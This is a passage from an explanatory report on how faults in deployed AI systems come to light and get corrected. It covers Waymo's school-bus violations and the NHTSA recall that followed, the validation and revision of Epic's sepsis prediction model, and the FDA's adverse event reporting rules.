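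The rule about priority vehicles was in place before August without causing this behaviour, so a test of either part alone could have missed the problem. A useful test would have needed a bus that stayed stopped with its lights flashing long enough for the car to try to leave. Waymo did not explain in the report whether the new method came from retraining a model or rewriting code, or how it had tested the release around school buses.

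Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, drew a wider conclusion in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, before the cause was widely understood. If the failures were new in the autumn of 2025, he wrote, then Waymo had driven its earlier safe miles on different software, and those miles could not show that the current version was safe. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. Those miles are still decent evidence about the many things the release did not change, but not about how the new predictions would interact with an old rule.

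The remedy was a software update. Cars running it no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

### Field monitoring, a phone video and bus cameras

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Nobody issued a citation. In October, while investigating a rise in the rate at which Waymo's cars passed buses with their stop arms out, its engineers identified the behaviour and traced it to the August software release. They were able to detect the problem because Waymo was already tracking that rate, which rose when the software got worse.

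Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its entire left side. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of this event from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

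Waymo said the car in Atlanta was leaving a driveway that the bus was blocking, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If that is right, two cars may have done much the same thing on the same day for different reasons. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles would not have helped in Atlanta, because the car could not detect the lights.

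NHTSA had to rely on the news because its Standing General Order covers crashes, and passing a bus without hitting anything is not a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a later case that the order did cover, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Waymo told the agency that same day and sent the required report on 28 January. NHTSA then opened a separate evaluation, also on 28 January, to examine whether the car was careful enough so near a school at drop-off time, and what it did after the impact. In the Atlanta near miss, it took 25 days and a viral video before NHTSA opened an investigation.

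In Austin, Texas, the school district had much better evidence. In 2024 it had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. When a camera caught a Waymo car, the district mailed the company a notice, as it would any other registered owner. Koopman thinks most of the reports come from Austin mainly because of these cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. The number of known violations in a city is therefore a poor guide to how well Waymo's cars drive there.

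### From hotfix to recall

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update, rather than wait for the next normal release. After what the company called successful validation, it updated the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event and before NHTSA had sent Waymo its formal questions. Probably few findings about a model have led to a change in every copy of it so quickly.

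Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November about the software updates, and the district understood that the problem had been solved. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied with a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

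The second half of that complaint is stronger than the first. On 5 November the roll-out had only begun. The district's 19 clips ended on 14 November, according to Hoodline's *austin schools blast waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025), three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. All five of the later violations could have involved cars still running the old software, so they do not prove that the hotfix failed. The district had a video of a child in the road, though, and understandably did not want to wait.

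The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Quartz's *waymo has a school bus problem* reports that Waymo refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, Tanya Topka, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or would stop driving during those hours, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for the fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA had asked Tesla the same question about a recall in 2021, when Tesla updated Autopilot without one.

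Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work on any of them. Its main effects were to put Waymo's explanation on the public record and to give NHTSA a specific remedy, with a completion date, that it could later examine.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman disputes that claim, and his rough calculation put Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Human drivers do often pass stopped buses, and the Austin district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a fair comparison requires knowing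 how often Waymo's cars and other cars each encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for Waymo's figure in its formal questions of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

The same letter shows that a regulator can demand far more evidence from a developer that keeps good records than the hospital in the blood thinner example could have obtained from its supplier. For every incident, NHTSA wanted video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after. It also wanted a reconstruction of the car's planned path and of the movements it had predicted for others, and an explanation of its decision. Waymo had to list every relevant change to the system since March 2020, with reasons, and any that it might make in the next 120 days. A company that fails to answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

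### Nineteen violations and twelve citations

In its recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations connected with the behaviour, while the district reported 19 violations in its letter. Both numbers may be correct, since citations and violations are different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the recalled behaviour | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
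| Austin school district | Violations by Waymo cars | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations by Waymo cars | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta schools | Violations by Waymo cars | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 |

The district counted every time a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses, whatever the reason, while Waymo counted only the citations it had linked to one fault. Waymo's total therefore leaves out the event of 22 September, which the company attributed to the fault but which led to no citation. Some notices may also have been slow to reach the people doing Waymo's count. And the district's period starts almost a month before most of Waymo's cars had the August release.

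Some of the missing seven may have had another cause. Figures from Atlanta weakly support this. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the release cannot have caused any that happened before 20 August because it did not yet exist. In the recall report, Waymo clearly explained one fault but did not claim that it caused every case of its cars passing a stopped bus.

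A car could pass a stopped school bus for any of several reasons, and a fix for one would not prevent the cases caused by the others. A regulator or a journalist could easily miss this, because the recall describes the defect by what the car does, which makes it sound like a single problem with a single solution.

### Testing with the district's buses

In early December 2025 Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo buses and a car park for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the two sides worked together for four hours. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff had done whatever Waymo's people asked, but that the cars later committed two or three more violations.

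Waymo described the session as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. It added that it was reviewing what it had learned and that it had seen "material improvement" since its software update.

The fault described in the recall report was that the software moved the car because it calculated that the car was in the way. But if Waymo was collecting pictures of "light patterns" in December, it probably suspected that its cars also had some trouble telling when a school bus was signalling. School buses from different manufacturers do not all look alike, and a system that has to recognise flashing lights needs examples of the variations. Koopman had raised a similar possibility. A stop sign on the side of a bus means something different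 from one on a post, and he would expect a system that learns its driving from examples to struggle with such rare exceptions. He added that nobody outside Waymo yet knew whether this was a cause.

For the district, the session was a rare chance to give evidence directly to a model developer, since its earlier letters had gone to two of Waymo's lawyers. It is unclear how useful the evidence was, because four hours in a car park could supply images of seven buses but could do little to reproduce a busy morning road, with oncoming traffic, children at the kerb and other drivers ignoring the stop arm. The violations that followed don't show that the data was useless, as Waymo may not have had time to build it into a release. By the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations in all.

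### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One of the January violations had a cause that no November change to the driving software could have removed. The NTSB, which had opened its own investigation, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

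The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. While it waited, a fourth car went past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

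The August fault does not seem to have contributed to this incident. The software correctly held the car still, and the car moved only after a human gave the software wrong information. Someone who saw only the bus camera's video would have seen a Waymo car stop and then drive on, as the recall report describes, and might well have concluded that the hotfix had failed. Only the record of the exchange with Michigan showed that a person, rather than the model, had caused the error.

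The agent's answer does not fully explain the incident, just as the distracted operator did not fully explain Uber's crash in Tempe. An investigator would want to know what the agent could see, for how long, and in what quality. The question is a little awkward because it asks two things at once, so a "No" might mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Four drivers had already passed the bus when the agent replied, which could have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. Waymo had also designed the system to let one person's answer release the car, even though waiting another minute would have been more cautious.

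The model was also part of the problem. The car sent the question to an agent because its software could not identify with certainty a school bus with its signals on, even in good light and with two stop arms out. Better recognition would have made the question unnecessary. Waymo could retrain the model, rewrite the question, train its agents differently, or require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Each would reduce the risk, but only retraining changes the model, and a finding of "agent error" would give Waymo no particular reason to retrain it.

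NHTSA had anticipated this possibility. In its letter of 3 December, almost six weeks before the event, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or an agent could decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the screen its agents use.

Other violations followed within days. On 14 January a Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs, and on 19 January another passed a bus while children were waiting to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents together, but it has described an exchange with a remote assistant only for the 12 January incident. The later violations might have had the same cause, or they might have resulted from the recognition problem alone or from a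 part of the original fault that remained.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query is the check, the last of the six steps. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal.

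NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. That may turn out to be damning, but the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if their rate fell. The fault was on most of the fleet for only about two months before the repair, whereas almost a year passed between the repair and the query, leaving far more time for incidents even excluding the summer holidays. People were also watching Waymo's cars around school buses much more closely by then. The rate at which the cars pass the buses they meet would settle the matter, and Waymo presumably supplied the figures for it in answer to the letter of December 2025.

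The public cannot work out the rate because NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The agency's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district. This does not match the district's own count, and nobody has explained the difference.

Austin alone had 19 violations before the hotfix was complete. If NHTSA included all of them, at least 20 incidents must have followed the fix to make up a majority. Yet Austin had recorded only five more by mid-January. Either many of the later incidents have never become public, or NHTSA left out many of the earlier ones.

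Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome further discussion of how recalls should work for software that a company keeps updating.

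The claim of eight months without a citation is encouraging, if true, because the Austin district still had its cameras. It would be a marked change from the autumn of 2025, when the district was counting one and a half violations a week. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools were closed for part of the eight months and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as Waymo's first case showed.

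Waymo's point about software recalls creates a difficulty for the regulator. The company has presumably released many versions since November 2025, and one of them may have fixed the problem that the hotfix did not. NHTSA could then find that the recall remedy was inadequate even though the cars now on the road behave well. Parents in Austin care about how the cars behave now, but the earlier failure matters just as much to anyone judging whether a developer's announcement of a fix can be trusted. Koopman asks how the industry can expect people to believe the next announcement.

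NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. It could end the recall query without further action or press Waymo for a new or wider recall. The NTSB's preliminary report of March 2026 contains facts but no probable cause, and the agency was still investigating in November. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. By then Waymo will have replaced the software several times, so the report is unlikely to help it find the bug. Koopman argues that the report will be useful to other developers of driverless cars instead. Their cars will also encounter school buses, and without the NTSB most of what Waymo has learned would remain a company secret.

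### Floods and construction zones

Waymo handled two later recalls in a different order. In the spring of 2026 it found that its software might let a car slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into the water. On the day of the incident that prompted the recall, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. All 3,791 affected vehicles had these interim measures by 20 April. The permanent remedy was still in development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The letter told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a permanent remedy.

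*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the next recall followed several incidents in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The software could let a car enter a closed section of motorway and continue at speed. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo first restricted motorway driving and promised an update that would detect construction zones and keep cars out of them. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) shows that the update was not ready in mid-June.

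A limit of this kind works even when the cause is uncertain. A car that stays off the motorway will not drive through a closed construction zone there, whether the fault lies in its cameras, its predictions, its maps or a remote assistant's answer. A software fix protects people only from the causes engineers have found. The limit is also easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can see whether Waymo cars are on the motorway. But it leaves the model unchanged, so the behaviour will return if the company lifts the limit too soon.

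The Austin district had asked for such a limit in November 2025, and it would have covered the January violation on East Oltorf Street, which happened in the middle of the morning period. Waymo had reasons to refuse. It believed that it had already found and repaired the fault, and the district's hours added up to more than eight a day, including both rush hours, which a taxi company would find hard to give up. Koopman suggests milder options. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used the apps that track school buses to route its cars away from them.

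Waymo made the choice itself in all three cases. No regulator ordered it to keep its cars off particular roads or to stop driving at particular times. Koopman notes that a person who had passed two dozen stopped school buses would probably have lost their licence. He would like states to adopt something like the penalty points they give human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in the relevant conditions.

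## Epic's sepsis prediction model

Waymo's engineers could trace a fault to one release partly because a camera can record a car driving past a school bus. It is much harder to see when a medical model fails to warn of an illness, because the patient gets worse, as people with that illness often do. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's model to predict sepsis. Researchers counted the sepsis cases it caught and missed over tens of thousands of hospital stays and found that it worked badly.

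### A score in the patient's record

Sepsis is involved in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems built the Epic Sepsis Model to identify patients at risk before they become seriously ill. Epic's records software serves 54 per cent of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

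The first version is a logistic regression, a simple kind of predictive model. It multiplies each relevant item in the patient's record, such as a temperature, laboratory result or drug order, by a fixed weight, then converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations.

Epic trained the model and supplies it to hospitals as part of its records software, so Epic is both the model developer and the product maker, and the hospital is the deployer. The model runs in the background and produces a new score for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. The hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert, and Epic suggested a score from 5 to 8. Because the hospital has a contract with the model's developer, a finding can reach the developer much more directly than in the blood-thinner example.

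The case did not begin with a regulator's investigation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*, a commentary from an advocacy group, argues that the model fit the agency's description of a device because it looks for patterns, prompts doctors to act urgently, and has opaque workings. But the commentary also quotes FDA guidance in which the agency said it did not intend "at this time" to enforce its device requirements. Adverse event reports would probably not have helped much, since somebody has to notice an event before reporting it. Some software of this kind now goes through the FDA. Bayesian Health, a competitor of Epic, announced clearance for its sepsis device in 2026, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

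### The 2021 validation at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. An external validation tests a model on patients from a place that did not supply its training data.

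The researchers first had to decide which patients had sepsis, which was difficult because doctors disagree about the definition. They counted a hospital stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or about 7 per cent, involved sepsis.

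The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. A perfect model would get 1, and tossing a coin would get 0.5. Epic's own documents listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

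At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity). Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The table scales the study's counts to 1,000 hospital stays.

| Out of 1,000 hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
| Patients who set off an alert | 181 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 22 |
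| Alerted patients who did not | 159 |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 44 |
| Alerted patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics | 5 |

A ward that admits 30 patients a week would see 1,000 in about eight months. In a typical week, five patients would set off an alert, and usually none or one of them would have sepsis. About once every seven weeks, an alert would identify a patient with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly. On average, one in eight patients who set off an alert would have sepsis, and a nurse who has checked seven without finding it may well check the eighth less carefully.

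Doctors recognised many cases without the model's help, so the 44 patients without an alert did not necessarily come to harm. The study shows how often the model failed, which an investigation of a single death could not have established. It does not show that any particular patient died because the model gave no alert.

This kind of study takes fairly little work for a hospital with the right staff, because the scores and diagnoses are already in its records and mainly need to be extracted and compared. An editorial published with the study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, Fierce Healthcare reported. The editorial also warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models locally, which would leave more of the job to developers.

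### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said it left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also thought the threshold, a score of 6, was too low for most staff. It might suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

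That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of 6 cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. The threshold of 6 was also within the range Epic recommended.

Epic later faced the opposite problem when another study found the model's alerts less timely. The company replied that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers did, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they show that the hospital could move the threshold to get fewer false alarms or earlier warnings, not both.

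Epic had a stronger argument about the patients whom doctors were slow to treat. The model flagged 183 of them at Michigan, and Epic said that in real use it would probably have identified these patients, who might otherwise have been missed. But staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients to find them, or 38 for each one found.

Some hospitals that used the alerts also reported favourable results. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. That was a before-and-after comparison, and a hospital that launches a sepsis campaign tends to find more mild cases,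 which by itself lowers the death rate.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. It said customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers. This access gave hospitals better evidence than most deployers get, but it did not help patients or outside researchers.

### Three explanations for the poor predictions

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins, not that Epic had miscalculated. Epic had trained its model on past cases, labelling a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the labels were unreliable. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering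 antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, even in cases where they recognised it late.

The model's inputs may have made this worse, because one of them was whether the patient had received antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order can look accurate without adding to what the doctor knows. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

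In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. In the strictest version, they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and before any sign that staff suspected it, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to show how ill a patient with an infection is).

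| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model, at the same hospital, can look very good or slightly worse than a coin toss, depending on when the evaluation stops counting its scores. This might explain some of the disagreement between Epic and its critics. It also fits a study at another hospital, cited by Kamran and colleagues, which found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

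Leakage explains only part of the drop. Less information is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a better measure than the full drop of how much Epic's model relied on the doctors.

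The third explanation is that hospitals differ. Weights that suit the three organisations in Epic's training data may not suit a cancer centre. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that used more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals to examine why performance varied. How complex a hospital's patients are and how common sepsis is there both seem to affect the predictions.

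Hospitals could do little about these causes, because Epic had chosen the model's labels, inputs and weights. They could adjust the threshold or change who received the alerts. In *AI in healthcare*, Bjarnason describes a health system where false alarms outnumbered true ones by about 30 to 1. The tool became useful there only after the hospital gave it to a dedicated team, which watched the scores and warned other staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis. This was a sensible fix, but it did not change the model that every other hospital was using.

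### How Epic revised the model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that customers received it in August (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022), while Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The changes closely match the criticisms. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

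The new definition, Sepsis-3, is an international consensus standard that requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, researchers identify a suspected infection from a culture and antibiotics in the patient's record, so the label still depends partly on doctors' decisions. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would be counted as not having had it.

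Epic also replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Dutta and colleagues describe local training at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. This made the group partly a developer, by the US government's reasoning about deployers who fine-tune models. Its copy of the model differs from everyone else's, so a fault found in one copy may not exist in another.

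It is less clear how the criticism reached the people who did this work. The researchers published their findings, reporters asked Epic about them, and Epic replied through the press. STAT (2022) presented the overhaul as following its own investigations into false alarms and missed cases. Epic told Becker's that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and described the upgrade as routine improvement. Both accounts could be right. The work took about a year and a half, so Epic had time to respond to outside criticism even if it began the project for other reasons, and customers may have complained privately before anyone published. Epic was in direct contact with researchers by February 2025, when two employees gave them the company's test results for the new version in a video meeting.

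### Obermeyer's work with a developer

Contact with the developer came much earlier in another case of a badly chosen label. Health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

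The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was already working with the algorithm's developer on the problem when the study came out. The finding was unusually easy for a developer to act on because it identified the quantity the algorithm should stop predicting and showed how much difference a better one would make. The first Michigan study gave Epic a failure rate and led to a dispute about definitions, and researchers worked out more of the causes later.

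### Independent tests of the second version

The best evidence comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. All four had trained the new version on their own data. The old version kept running in the background without sending alerts, so both models scored the same patients.

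The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. It also remained fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The old model had done no better than chance on this measure.

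Two other studies ran the new version silently, so its alerts could not influence the orders that later helped define who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the locally trained model at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Epic's standard version, without local training, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston.

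| Study of the second version | Encounters | Local training | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Epic's own figures for the new version, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88, are close to what the independent researchers found, unlike its figures for the first version. The Tufts result also suggests that the standard model transfers to new hospitals better than the first version did, although one hospital group is not enough to show how much local training improves performance.

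The new version still raises false alarms. At Michigan, it would flag about 190 patients in every 1,000 stays, roughly as many as in 2021, but those alerts would now catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases instead of a third. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and the later one left out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients became septic within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the scores that early.

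The model may also still depend partly on doctors' actions. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores produced after the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but excluding those produced after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues raise a more general objection to these numbers. An AUC for a whole stay uses only the patient's highest score, but staff have to respond to alerts as they come. When the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC at Tufts fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. In the Tufts data, muting worsened the results, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

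None of the three studies measured whether the new version saves lives, but there is strong evidence that it predicts sepsis better than the old one. Even so, many hospitals have not switched. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Waymo could update its own cars, but each of Epic's customers has to decide to switch, and then find people who can train and test the new model on its own patients.

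## Medical devices with AI and the FDA's adverse event reports

If the FDA regulates a piece of software as a medical device, federal law requires hospitals to tell the manufacturer when the software may have killed or seriously injured someone. Congress created this duty in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, according to an FDA notice on its reporting rules. By contrast, no regulator expected hospitals to tell Epic when its sepsis model missed a patient.

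### Who reports to whom

An adverse event report is a notice to a health regulator that a medical product may have caused harm or malfunctioned. The table follows FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | To the manufacturer (to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown), within 10 working days | No duty to report |
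| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the manufacturer, within 30 days |
| Manufacturer | To the FDA, within 30 days | To the FDA, within 30 days | To the FDA, within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |

A manufacturer has only five working days to report an event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The duties in the first row also apply to nursing homes and outpatient centres, but not to doctors' offices.

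When a patient is injured but survives, the hospital reports the injury to the device's manufacturer, which then reports it to the FDA. This informs the people who can repair the device, but it also lets the company whose device may have caused the injury write the official account.

Near misses may never be reported. If a radiologist notices that the software has marked the wrong lung and corrects it, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone, though it may report the error voluntarily. If the hospital complains to the manufacturer, even by phone, the manufacturer has to assess whether the complaint describes a reportable event.

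Under these rules, the manufacturer is the company responsible for the device, and it may have bought the device's model from another developer. The rules do not require it to pass reports on to that developer. A manufacturer that receives a report about another company's device must forward the report to the FDA, according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

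MAUDE is the public database that holds these reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for looking up adverse events, which was to replace seven older databases and publish reports in real time. MAUDE was due to move into it by the end of May. In May the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) still listed device data as to come, and in mid-July *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) described MAUDE as updated monthly. The new system should let people read reports sooner, but it does not add information to them.

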